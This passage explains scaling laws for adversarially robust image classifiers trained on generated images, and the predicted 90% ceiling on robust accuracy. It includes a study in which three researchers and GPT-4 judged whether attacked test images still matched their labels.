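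The formula also shows when long training is worth the computation. The previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same total computation, was almost a point more robust. Using a network half the ideal size raises the computation needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%, and the smaller network takes less computation to run once trained.

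But scale alone won't solve the problem, because the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Researchers are therefore looking for other ways to use the same generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images consistently improves adversarial training, beyond the gains from generated images.

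### Why accuracy may stop at 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer show what their labels describe. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. Some were too unclear to recognise, and for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

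If people also classified correctly every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit that the formula predicts. Three people from one research team are a small sample, but their accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 25 points lower with the attack than without it, so most of these images weren't just hard to begin with.

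This is direct evidence for implicit label noise, for which Chengyu Dong and colleagues could only estimate a lower bound. A perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in at least 7% of test images. The share is probably smaller in an ordinary training run, because attacks on very robust networks tend to change images in ways that also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues also found some invalid images among training attacks, and more data can't correct those labels.
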